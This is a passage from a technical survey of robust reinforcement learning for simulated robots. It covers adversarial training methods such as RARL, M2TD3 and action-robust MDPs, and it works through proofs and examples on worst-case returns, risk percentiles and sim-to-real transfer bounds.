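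$$R^*=\max_\pi\min_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\right].$$

Pinto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference in such a game, but those proofs do not automatically extend to policies limited to what a particular neural network can represent. Whether the solution also solves a robust MDP depends on how the forces change the dynamics.

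The adversary acts at points that the engineer selects, and it can reach parts of the system that the agent's motors cannot push directly.

| Simulated robot | What the agent controls | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers the adversary chooses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Force on the cart | Center of the pendulum | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 joints | Torso and both feet | 6 |
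| Swimmer | 2 joints | Center of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | 3 joints | Foot | 2 |
| Walker2D | 6 joints | Both feet | 4 |

Solving the game exactly would require solving a smaller game at every observed state, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL instead alternates between two ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

1. Start with random networks for both players.
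2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both players acting, and use the agent's actions and rewards to improve the agent. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the agent. Run new episodes and improve the adversary in the same way, using the negated rewards.
4. Return to step 2. Pinto and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on the pendulum and 500 on the other robots.
5. Keep the agent's policy and discard the adversary.

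While one player trains, the other is frozen and acts as part of the environment, so a standard algorithm can train both. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can change a policy. They kept retraining the adversary because an agent trained against an unchanging one could overfit to that adversary's pushes.

The learned pushes were well aimed. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The pole would then fall unless the cart sped up, which could take the cart out of bounds. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down. The hopper's adversary pushed horizontally to slow the robot while its foot was in the air, and upward to reduce friction while the foot was on the ground.

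The upward push imitates a slippery floor, which supports the premise that forces can stand in for modelling errors. But a force can match an error exactly only if the adversary can push wherever the error acts and as hard as the error requires. The half kilogram in the torso corresponds to a force on the torso, but the hopper's adversary can push only on the foot. With bounded forces at a few chosen points, the premise is a heuristic, and whether it works for a given robot has to be tested.

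RARL also drops the penalty on disturbances, so its adversary has no incentive to use less force than its limit allows. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs and a quadratic penalty on the adversary, the game has an equilibrium in which both players respond linearly to the state, and adversarial training can find H-infinity controllers. RARL's hopper meets none of these conditions, so the small gain theorem's guarantee does not carry over to it. Restraining the adversary can also stabilize training. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) does this by rewarding the adversary for damage relative to the squared force it uses.

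### Does a force limit act like a percentile?

Pinto and colleagues justify RARL with the tail criterion, which here is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the dynamics. Rajeswaran and colleagues sampled simulators to find bad episodes. Pinto and colleagues argue that an adversary trained to minimize the return will produce such episodes directly, and that a larger limit on the adversary's force corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$.

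There is an exact result to compare this with. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next state. At step $t$, it multiplies the probability of the transition that occurs by a factor $\delta_t$. The product of these factors along any episode may not exceed a budget $\eta$:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta.$$

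They proved that, for any fixed policy, the lowest expected return this adversary can force equals the average return over the worst fraction $1/\eta$ of episodes. With a budget of 10, this is the average over the worst tenth.

For example, suppose a robot takes two steps, slips with probability 0.1 on each, and earns 100 minus 50 per slip. Two slips have probability 0.01 and exactly one has probability 0.18. The worst tenth of episodes therefore includes every episode with two slips, and the rest have one slip, so the average return is 45. An adversary with a budget of 10 can make the first slip certain, which multiplies its probability by 10 and uses up the budget. The second slip still has probability 0.1, so the expected return is also 45.

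If the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 10 on *every* step, it makes both slips certain and the return is 0, which is the average over the worst hundredth of episodes. Applying the same limit per step gives a much more extreme percentile, and a longer episode would make it more extreme still. RARL's force limit is also per step, so the adversary can push at full strength throughout an episode. The percentile, if there is one, would therefore depend on the episode's length as well as the force.

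For most simulated robots there is no such percentile. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) show in *ACReL* that the exact result requires random transitions and an adversary that changes only the probabilities of next states that could already occur. In the standard physics simulators, the current state and the forces fully determine the next state, so there are no probabilities to reweight. A push on the hopper's foot takes it to a state that had probability zero without the push, and multiplying zero by any finite factor still gives zero.

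The two scales also differ at their ends. At $\alpha=1$ the tail criterion still covers many simulators, while RARL with zero force is ordinary training on a single simulator. At the other end, the criterion is limited to the worst dynamics in the engineer's distribution, but a large enough force limit lets the adversary make the task impossible, as Pinto and colleagues point out.

Part of the argument still holds. A higher force limit gives the adversary every option it had before and some new ones, so the worst-case return of a fixed policy can only fall or stay the same, as the tail average does when $\alpha$ shrinks. Pinto and colleagues also compare RARL to hard-example mining, in which training concentrates on cases that the learner gets wrong. This description fits better because it does not require a distribution, and RARL never specifies one. An engineer who raises the force limit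 makes training harder but cannot tell which percentile the policy is now optimized for.

Godbout and colleagues built a learned adversary whose budget $\eta$ corresponds to the percentile $\alpha=1/\eta$. The adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget, and chooses a factor $\delta_t$ for each state. After a transition to state $s_{t+1}$, the budget becomes $\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t/\delta_t(s_{t+1})$. At equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best one for that percentile, and at an approximate equilibrium it is correspondingly close to the best. This requires access to the simulator's transition probabilities and networks expressive enough to represent both optimal players.

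The equivalence still holds for a fixed policy, but it is less useful for computing the best policy than it first appeared. Chow and colleagues proposed computing it backward through time, with the remaining risk level as part of the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which this method chooses an action with an estimated tail return of 100 when the true value is 0. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace such errors to the method assigning risk levels inconsistently across an episode. They recommend training a separate policy for each target percentile.

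A budgeted adversary can also keep the agent from practicing in likely situations. In the two-step example, the adversary makes the first slip certain, so the agent never practices what to do after a firm first step, though the real robot takes one nine times out of ten. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) reports that the method of Chow and colleagues plans for the worst possible future after such good luck, which is more cautious than the tail criterion requires.

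### Adversaries that choose the simulator's parameters

Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary in a simulator could have "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass, but their experiments used only forces. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) developed M2TD3, an algorithm whose adversary sets such parameters directly. The engineer gives a range for each parameter, such as 0.1 to 3 for the hopper's friction coefficient. They assume that the real system matches some point $\xi$ in these ranges, which stays fixed during an episode. This assumption would suit a factory that wants one controller for many robot arms with slightly different masses, or a robot that wears very little during an episode.

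The critic takes the parameters as an input. For a policy $\pi$, it learns the function

$$Q(s,a,\xi)=r_\xi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state under parameters $\xi$. Peng and colleagues also gave their critic the simulator's parameters, but M2TD3 uses them for a search as well. Because the critic is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how its estimate changes with $\xi$ and move $\xi$ in the direction that lowers the return.

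Training proceeds as follows.

1. Draw $\xi$ at the start of each episode, uniformly from the ranges for the first 100,000 steps. After that, draw it near one of five candidate worst parameters, favoring the candidates that have most often been the worst.
2. Store every transition together with its $\xi$, and update the critic at every step on a random batch of stored transitions.
3. At every second step, use the critic to estimate the policy's return under each of the five candidates, and select the candidate with the lowest estimate.
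4. Adjust the policy slightly to raise that estimate, and adjust the selected candidate slightly to lower it. The other four candidates stay where they are.
5. Replace a candidate with a random one if it is very close to another, or if it has been the worst in no more than about 5 percent of recent updates.

The method needs more than one candidate because the worst parameter value changes as the policy improves. On the half-cheetah with unknown friction, it moved between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. A single candidate following the slope of the critic's estimate could get stuck near 0.1, and the policy would become robust only around that value. On a pendulum with unknown mass, using one candidate instead of five lowered the average worst-case return from 822 to 577, though results varied widely between training runs. Removing the 5 percent rule lowered it by a similar amount, while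 removing the rule against close candidates did not lower it.

The small simultaneous steps deliberately replace RARL's alternating updates. Tanabe and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize $y^2-x^2+cxy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it, with the equilibrium at $x=y=0$. If the players take turns jumping to their best responses, the updates are $x\leftarrow(c/2)y$ and $y\leftarrow-(c/2)x$. With $c=4$ and $y=1$ initially, $x$ becomes 2, $y$ becomes $-4$, $x$ becomes $-8$, and the values keep growing. If both players instead move at the same time, each by 0.1 times its slope in the direction that improves its own result, the values spiral in to zero. RARL reduces the problem by taking a limited number of updates in each phase rather than jumping to a best response. The simultaneous method has no guarantee of success with neural networks either.

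M2TD3's estimate of the worst case is also approximate. It evaluates each candidate parameter on states from past episodes, which the robot reached under many different parameters, rather than only on states it would reach under that candidate. Gradually sampling the parameters for new episodes closer to the candidates reduces this mismatch, but sampling too close too early would leave the critic inaccurate for other parameters, and the search could miss the true worst one.

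The two adversaries represent different kinds of uncertainty. RARL's hopper adversary chooses a new force at every step in response to the robot's state, while M2TD3's adversary sets one value of friction or mass for the whole episode. A fixed friction coefficient can't reproduce the effect of a well-timed push, and pushing on the foot can't exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. M2TD3 protects only against errors in the parameters that the engineer has named. RARL doesn't need a list of parameters, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to errors in any particular one.

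The adversary can also change the parameters at every step. Tanabe and colleagues adapted an earlier method, M3DDPG, whose critic assumes that the adversary picks the worst $\xi$ separately for each next state. They consider this too pessimistic when the real parameter is constant, because the same robot cannot be heaviest when it jumps and lightest when it lands.

However, M2TD3's policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so it cannot use earlier steps to infer the constant parameter $\xi$. A policy with memory might have a higher worst-case return, as in the corridor with two doors.

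## Adversaries that alter the agent's own actions

RARL's adversary pushes on chosen parts of the robot and M2TD3's sets the simulator's parameters, so both need a simulator that the engineer can alter. An adversary can instead change the agent's own commands before the motors carry them out, so the engineer doesn't have to choose where forces act or which parameters vary. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this game, each with a single setting, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

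### Taking over an action or blending into it

In the *probabilistic action-robust MDP* (PR-MDP), the agent picks an action $a_t$ and the adversary picks an action $b_t$ from the same set. The system then carries out the action

$$u_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\ b_t & \text{with probability } \alpha.\end{cases}$$

In the *noisy action-robust MDP* (NR-MDP), the system always carries out a blend of the two:

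$$u_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,b_t.$$

Blending requires actions that can be averaged, such as motor torques, while the PR-MDP also works for moves on a grid. In both versions, each player sees the state but not the other's current choice. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest return against the worst adversary policy $\sigma$:

$$\max_\pi\min_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,u_t)\right].$$

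At $\alpha=0$, the PR-MDP and NR-MDP are both ordinary MDPs. At $\alpha=0.1$, the PR-MDP adversary has full control on one step in ten, on average. The NR-MDP adversary interferes on every step, but a motor still delivers 90 percent of the commanded torque, plus or minus up to 10 percent of the maximum torque.

Tessler and colleagues suggest a physical interpretation of each. The PR-MDP resembles abrupt interruptions, such as someone pushing the robot. The NR-MDP resembles a constant interfering force. It therefore also resembles an error in the robot's mass, since a robot heavier than expected moves as if something were pushing against it.

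### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a walker has to choose between two paths. The cliff path has a reward of 10 at its end, but three of its steps are beside the edge, and a fall ends the walk with a reward of 0. The inland path has a reward of 8, and a wrong step there doesn't reduce it. Rewards are not discounted.

Without an adversary, the cliff path is better. In a PR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary gets control with probability 0.1 on each of the three steps and uses it to step over the edge. The agent survives all three steps with probability $0.9^3$, so the cliff path is worth $10\times0.9^3=7.29$. The inland path is worth 8, so the agent goes inland. The agent switches paths where $10(1-\alpha)^3=8$, at $\alpha\approx0.07$.

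The result depends on the adversary choosing the worst action. If the adversary instead picked at random among four directions, only one of which leads over the edge, the chance of a fall would be 0.025 per step. The cliff path would then be worth about 9.27, and the agent would take it.

The PR-MDP still averages over when the adversary gets control, because that happens at random and the adversary chooses only what to do once it has control. At $\alpha=0.02$ the cliff path is worth 9.41, so the agent takes it and falls on about 6 percent of its walks. The path is optimal under this criterion because the falls are rare enough.

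### The PR-MDP as a robust MDP

An adversary who follows a fixed policy $\sigma$ can be folded into the simulator. If the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of next state $s'$ becomes

$$P_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b),$$

and the reward becomes the same mixture of $r(s,a)$ and the average reward under $\sigma$. The adversary's choice of $\sigma$ is therefore a choice of dynamics. The uncertainty set contains one altered simulator for every possible policy $\sigma$, and each is a mixture of the true dynamics and the dynamics under that policy. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the PR-MDP is exactly a robust MDP over this set. In the cliff example, the worst member is the simulator in which a forward step beside the edge succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a fall with probability 0.1.

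The equivalence requires a single adversary policy to determine both the rewards and the dynamics, although Tessler and colleagues write the two sets separately. Suppose one wrong action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, and another gives a reward of 10 and leads to a state worth 0. The agent collects 10 either way. If nature could combine the first action's reward with the second action's next state, the agent would collect 0, which cannot happen in the game.

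The uncertainty set is rectangular because the adversary's action in one state does not limit its action in another. Rectangularity was an unrealistic assumption for friction, made for computational convenience, but here it follows from the definition of the game.

Suppose wind blows the walker over the edge on 5 percent of forward steps. With $\alpha=0.1$ this is inside the set, because an adversary who steps off the edge on half of the steps it controls and walks forward on the other half has the same effect. The adversary can copy the agent's own action on any step it controls, so the guarantee for a policy trained at $\alpha$ also covers any lower rate of interference. A gust that carried the walker two cells at once would be outside the set, because no available action does that.

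### Why a fixed action is enough

In a two-player game the best strategy is often random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Tessler and colleagues proved that the PR-MDP always has an optimal policy that chooses one fixed action in each state. The reason is visible in the equation for the optimal value $v^*(s)$, the return from state $s$ when both players play their best. Let $Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')$ be the value of carrying out action $a$ now. Then

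$$v^*(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q^*(s,b).$$

Only one player's action is carried out, so the value splits into a term that depends on the agent's choice and a term that depends on the adversary's. The agent cannot affect the second term, and a single action maximizes the first. The value is also the same whichever player commits first.

Rearranging the same equation gives $\max_a Q^*-\alpha\,(\max_a Q^*-\min_b Q^*)$. In each state the agent loses $\alpha$ times the gap in value between the best and worst actions, so it learns to avoid states where a mistake would greatly reduce its return. In the last state beside the cliff, the gap is 10, so the value is $10-0.1\times10=9$. The values one and two steps earlier are 8.1 and 7.29. If the adversary can also act at the fork between the paths, it sends the walker toward the cliff one time in ten, and the value of the whole walk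 is $0.9\times8+0.1\times7.29\approx7.93$.

### How policy iteration converges

If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states, a simple procedure computes the solution:

1. Fix the adversary's policy. The agent now faces an ordinary MDP, so compute its best policy.
2. In every state, find the action that would do the most damage under the current values.
3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward those actions, and return to step 1.

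In the cliff example with $\eta=1$, suppose the first adversary walks forward just as the agent would. The agent's best reply is the cliff path, worth 10. The adversary then switches to stepping off at all three places beside the edge, since that is the worst action for the agent there. The agent replies with the inland path, and after that neither player gains by changing.

Let $v_k$ be the value after round $k$. Theorem 3 of Tessler and colleagues bounds the largest error over all states:

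$$\|v_k-v^*\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*\|_\infty.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=1$, the error shrinks by at least 10 percent per round and falls to a tenth of its initial size within 22 rounds. With $\eta=0.1$, the guaranteed reduction is 1 percent per round, and the same progress can take 230 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate approximation errors better but did not prove it.

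The proof relies on the value never rising. The agent always plays its best reply to the current adversary, so its value is never below $v^*$, and each change by the adversary lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. In general two-player games, the adversary's update in step 2 must account for the agent's reply, which requires solving a small game in every state. In the PR-MDP, the two choices don't interact within a time step, so a plain minimization gives the same answer.

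Robots have too many states for a table, so Tessler and colleagues also trained neural networks for both players, with a critic that estimates the return of the mixed behavior. For the PR-MDP, they chose to update the agent ten times for each adversary update. They call this version a heuristic because the convergence proof assumes exact computation.

### When the agent has to randomize

Nothing similar holds for the NR-MDP, because there the two actions meet inside the reward and the dynamics. Let actions lie in $[-1,1]$, let $\alpha=0.5$, and let the reward be the size of the executed action, $|0.5a+0.5b|$. If the agent always plays some fixed $a$, the adversary plays $b=-a$, and the reward is 0. If the agent flips a coin between $-1$ and $1$, its expected reward is

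$$\tfrac12\,|0.5+0.5b|+\tfrac12\,|-0.5+0.5b|=0.5$$

for every $b$ the adversary could choose. No strategy does better, since an adversary that plays 0 holds the agent to 0.5.

The proof by Tessler and colleagues uses the squared action as the reward instead. The coin flip has a smaller advantage against a weaker adversary, but the advantage does not vanish. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the reward above, the best fixed action earns 0.8 and the coin flip earns 0.9. The coin flip helps only if the adversary cannot see how the coin landed.

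Randomizing helps here because the good actions are at opposite extremes and the bad one lies between them. A robot that must steer left or right around a post faces a similar problem, because an adversary that knows which way the robot will turn can push it back toward the post. If the reward for a single step is concave in the executed action, meaning that an action midway between two others always gives at least their average reward, a fixed action is enough.

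With the need to randomize, the PR-MDP training procedure no longer applies unchanged, because the adversary's update requires solving a small game in each state. Tessler and colleagues still trained two networks that each output a single action, although they had proved that this can be strictly worse than the best random policy. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead search for a probability distribution over policies by adding noise to the updates of both networks.

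An agent can overfit to an adversary that outputs one fixed action per state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while such an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Because the wind is predictable, the robot learns to lean into it and may become unstable once the wind is gone. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the robot against several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode.

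*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the blend with a sum, $u_t=a_t+\delta_t$, where the adversary chooses $\delta_t$ within a fixed bound on the size of each component. This does not scale down the agent's command. With a bound of 0.1, a command of 1 becomes at least 0.9, whereas the blend with $\alpha=0.1$ can reduce it to 0.8.

### What one number leaves out

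Tessler and colleagues call it a major advantage that the engineer supplies only $\alpha$, or at most a separate $\alpha$ for each state, and does not have to describe an uncertainty set. They also acknowledge that the method cannot handle every kind of worst case. The value of $\alpha$ and the available actions determine the set, so the engineer cannot extend it to cover a particular concern.

An adversary that alters actions can imitate some errors in a system's mass, but not all of them. Take a cart on a level, frictionless track, driven by a force between $-1$ and $1$, in an NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$. An adversary that always opposes the agent with $b=-a$ turns each force $a$ into $0.8a$, so the cart responds exactly as if it were 25 percent heavier. Imitating a cart 50 percent heavier requires $\alpha$ of about 0.17. But no adversary can make the executed force larger than 1, so it cannot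 imitate a lighter cart when the agent pushes at full force.

Changes to the agent's actions are less able to reproduce changes in a legged robot's dynamics. Extra weight in the hopper's torso acts like a force on the torso, but the hopper's three motors can push only at its joints. Lower friction under the foot changes how the ground responds, and in general no change of joint torque has the same effect. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that the NR-MDP covers only changes in dynamics that a change of action could reproduce, and Vinitsky and colleagues place large changes in mass and friction outside it. The PR-MDP has the same limit, since its adversary also picks from the agent's actions. A policy from either method may still tolerate such changes, but the guarantee does not cover them.

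The value of $\alpha$ is also hard to set. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained NR-MDP policies on simulated robots with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and at 0.2. The weak adversary left the return in the unchanged simulator about the same. The strong one lowered it markedly on the hopper and the half-cheetah, but in most tasks its policies lost a smaller share of their return when the robot's mass changed. Between these values the return tended to fall as $\alpha$ rose, though not steadily, so finding a good compromise would take several training runs. Their method avoids this search by adjusting $\alpha$ during training according to the distance between the two players' actions. However, the final policy no longer corresponds to a game with a stated $\alpha$, and so to a known uncertainty set.

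### How many episodes robustness costs

Policy iteration assumes known dynamics. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies how much experience an agent needs if it has to learn them. The setting is a PR-MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent trains in an unperturbed simulator, where the algorithm imitates the adversary by playing a harmful action with probability $\alpha$.

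The algorithm keeps two estimates of the value of each action, one deliberately too high and one deliberately too low. The agent's policy follows the high estimates, so it tries actions that might turn out to be good, and the adversary's policy follows the low ones. With high probability, the true optimal value lies between the two, and the gap between them bounds how much worse the current policy can be than the best one. The algorithm returns this bound with the policy as a certificate.

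To come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors and for small enough $\epsilon$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is 40,000 episodes for $\epsilon=1$ and 160,000 for $\epsilon=0.5$, before constants. An ordinary MDP is the special case $\alpha=0$, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can learn ordinary MDPs with fewer episodes than this order. Robustness to a PR-MDP adversary therefore costs essentially no extra data, at least when there are few enough states to list. General algorithms for two-player games also solve the problem, but their guarantees require more episodes by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$.

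### Rewarding random actions instead of training an adversary

Some widely used algorithms already make the agent's actions random during training. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds a bonus to the reward at every step, a coefficient $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy's action choice, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state earns no bonus. Researchers introduced the bonus mainly to encourage exploration, but noticed that the resulting policies also coped better with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tried to explain why in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

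They first consider an adversary that changes the reward. Against a given policy, the worst reward function in their set lowers the reward most for the actions the policy chooses most often. A policy with higher entropy spreads its choices more, so it loses less reward to this adversary. In this case, the maximum-entropy objective exactly equals the worst-case return.

The result for dynamics is weaker. A change in the dynamics makes some runs more likely and others less likely, and its effect on the average return is the same as if each run's reward were multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. This turns a change of dynamics into a change of reward. Taking logarithms converts the product of ratios into a sum, at the price of an inequality. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the worst-case return over a certain set of dynamics has a lower bound that rises with the maximum-entropy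 objective, provided that the agent trains on a pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode and $\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. A larger coefficient $\beta$ gives a more random policy and a larger set.

The theorem explains less than its title suggests. Its lower bound can be far below the true worst case. The set of dynamics the theorem covers depends on the policy, so an engineer cannot write the set down before training and check whether it includes the real robot. Few users train on the pessimistic reward, which requires knowing how random the dynamics are. The theorem also assumes positive rewards and dynamics of finite entropy. Standard physics simulators are deterministic, so with continuous states the entropy is minus infinity, and the theorem applies only if the engineer adds noise.

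*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that no better version of this argument can turn the bound into an equality. Suppose a bonus computed only from the policy and the nominal dynamics always equaled the difference between ordinary and worst-case return. If every step gives the same reward, the return is the same under all dynamics, so the bonus must be zero. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, it must also be zero for every other reward, including those for which the two returns differ. The proof doesn't apply to the PR-MDP penalty, because the gap between the best and worst action depends on the reward.

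They also proved that an entropy bonus of any size can, in some MDPs, lower the tail criterion (the average return over the worst runs) arbitrarily far. This happens because the bonus does not favor runs with predictable outcomes.

The bonus can still produce the same caution as training against an adversary. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) combined it with a penalty for failure on a grid with a cliff. Away from the edge, all four moves are safe, and the entropy can reach $\log 4\approx1.39$. Beside the edge, only three are safe, so a policy that avoids the fall can reach only $\log 3\approx1.10$. Walking along the cliff therefore earns a smaller bonus per step, and the preferred route moves inland as $\beta$ rises. In a simulated pendulum and hopper, policies trained with a larger bonus and no added noise avoided failure under stronger random disturbances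 to their actions.

Too large an entropy bonus made some of the hoppers stand still, and a large enough bonus can outweigh any fixed penalty for falling. Even with a suitable penalty, a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, including the step over the edge. Massiani and colleagues therefore run only the most likely action in each state, and prove that this policy avoids failure when the penalty is high enough and nothing disturbs the actions. They show its robustness to disturbed actions only in experiments, with random noise rather than an adversary.

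## Proofs about how well domain-randomized policies transfer

A policy with the best average return over many simulators could still do badly on the simulator that matches the real robot. Chen and colleagues proved limits on how badly such a policy can do when it is trained with no data from the real system. Later work extends their framework or studies a simpler class of systems in more detail.

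### The framework

Suppose an engineer has $M$ simulators with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics $P_1,\dots,P_M$. The real system is one of them, but the engineer doesn't know which. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step gives an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, so a policy's total reward can't fall short of the optimum by more than $H$. The policy is trained on a latent MDP in which each simulator has probability $1/M$.

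The loss of a policy $\pi$ on simulator $m$ is

$$\ell_m(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P_m)-R(\pi,P_m).$$

If simulator $m$ is the real system, this is the transfer loss.

Chen and colleagues also assume an *oracle*, an idealized training procedure that always finds the policy with the highest average return over the $M$ simulators. That policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$, may use the whole history of the episode. This assumption lets them study transfer separately from training.

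### From the average loss to the loss on one simulator

Suppose that some reference policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most $C$ on every simulator. Its average loss is then at most $C$. Because $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest average return, and the best possible return on each simulator is the same whichever policy we evaluate, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ also has the lowest average loss:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\ \le\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C.$$

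No loss is negative, so the loss on any one simulator is at most the sum of all $M$ losses:

$$\ell_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\le MC\qquad\text{for every } m.$$

With $C=2$ and $M=100$, the policy may lose as much as 200 on the real system. The factor of 100 comes from averaging over the simulators. A policy that loses nothing on 99 simulators and 199 on the last has an average loss of 1.99, so the oracle ranks it above a policy that loses 2 on all of them.

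The reference policy appears only in the proof, so nobody has to train it. The argument also works for non-uniform distributions. If the engineer gave the real system probability $\nu$, the bound is $C/\nu$. For example, if the engineer gave the true friction a probability of 1/1000, the bound is $1000\,C$.

### How the loss grows with the length of the episode

The remaining step is to construct a reference policy with a small $C$. Chen and colleagues do this by assuming that, in every simulator, an agent that knows the dynamics can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. An early mistake then does limited harm, because the agent can always go back. Up to constant factors, their bounds are as follows, where $S$ is the number of states.

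| Situation | Transfer loss |
|---|---|
| Every two simulators differ by at least $\delta$ somewhere | at most $DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ |
| Any $M$ simulators | at most $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
| Hardest set of $M$ simulators, any policy | at least $\sqrt{DMH}$ |

Lengthening the episode from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the first bound by at most 8 and the second, apart from a small logarithmic factor, by about 32. In both cases the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer.

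The first bound requires that, for any two simulators, there is a state and an action where the probabilities of the next states differ by a total of at least $\delta$. For the wet and dry floors, with slip rates of 80 and 20 percent, the total difference is 1.2. The reference policy identifies the real system by elimination:

1. Take two simulators that are still on the list, and find the state and action where their predictions differ most.
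2. Go to that state and try that action, repeatedly, until there are $n_0$ results.
3. Discard the simulator under which those results are less likely, and repeat until one simulator is left.
4. Follow the best policy for that simulator until the episode ends.

The fastest route to the state in step 2 depends on the dynamics, which the agent doesn't know, so it follows the best route under each of the $M$ simulators in turn, for $2D$ steps each. The route for the correct simulator reaches the state within $2D$ steps at least half the time, so each result takes at most about $4DM$ steps in expectation. With $M-1$ comparisons of $n_0$ results each, identification takes on the order of $DM^2n_0$ steps. Going from the average over simulators to a single simulator adds another factor of $M$.

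The number $n_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $H$. A wrong identification could reduce the total reward by up to $H$, but its probability falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials make up for a much longer episode. However, $n_0$ is proportional to $1/\delta^4$. If the slip rates were 20 and 21 percent, $\delta$ would be 0.02 and the bound about 13 million times larger than for the wet and dry floors. Fickinger and colleagues later proved a tighter bound, which grows with $H$ and $M$ as $M^3\log(MH)$.

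When simulators can be nearly identical, the agent may never find out which one it is in. The second reference policy instead optimistically assumes that the real system is whichever remaining simulator has the highest achievable reward per step, and acts accordingly. If the real system behaves like that simulator, the policy earns at least as much per step as the best policy for the real system. If it doesn't, prediction errors add up, and the agent discards the simulator once they exceed what chance would explain. The agent loses little reward per step when it confuses two similar simulators, and it soon stops confusing two very different ones. The worst case lies in between and gives a loss of order $\sqrt H$.

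No training method can improve on that rate in general. Suppose one of $M$ actions has a slightly higher average reward than the others, and each simulator has a different best action. If the advantage is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, the agent cannot reliably find the best action within $H$ steps, so it loses about $\sqrt{M/H}$ on most of them, or $\sqrt{MH}$ in total. Chen and colleagues strengthen this example to get $\sqrt{DMH}$. The proof assumes only that the agent does not know which simulator is real, so the limit also applies to policies from adversarial training.

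The upper and lower bounds match in $H$ but not in $M$ or $D$, and the upper bound is weak for episodes of ordinary length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound $D\sqrt{M^3H}$ is smaller than $H$ only when $H$ exceeds $D^2M^3$. With $D=10$, that is 100,000 steps for ten simulators and 100 million for a hundred. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a cart to balance a pole in simulated episodes of 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. For episodes like these, the theorem shows that averaging is sound in principle, but its bound is too loose to be useful.

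### Why the proofs need memory

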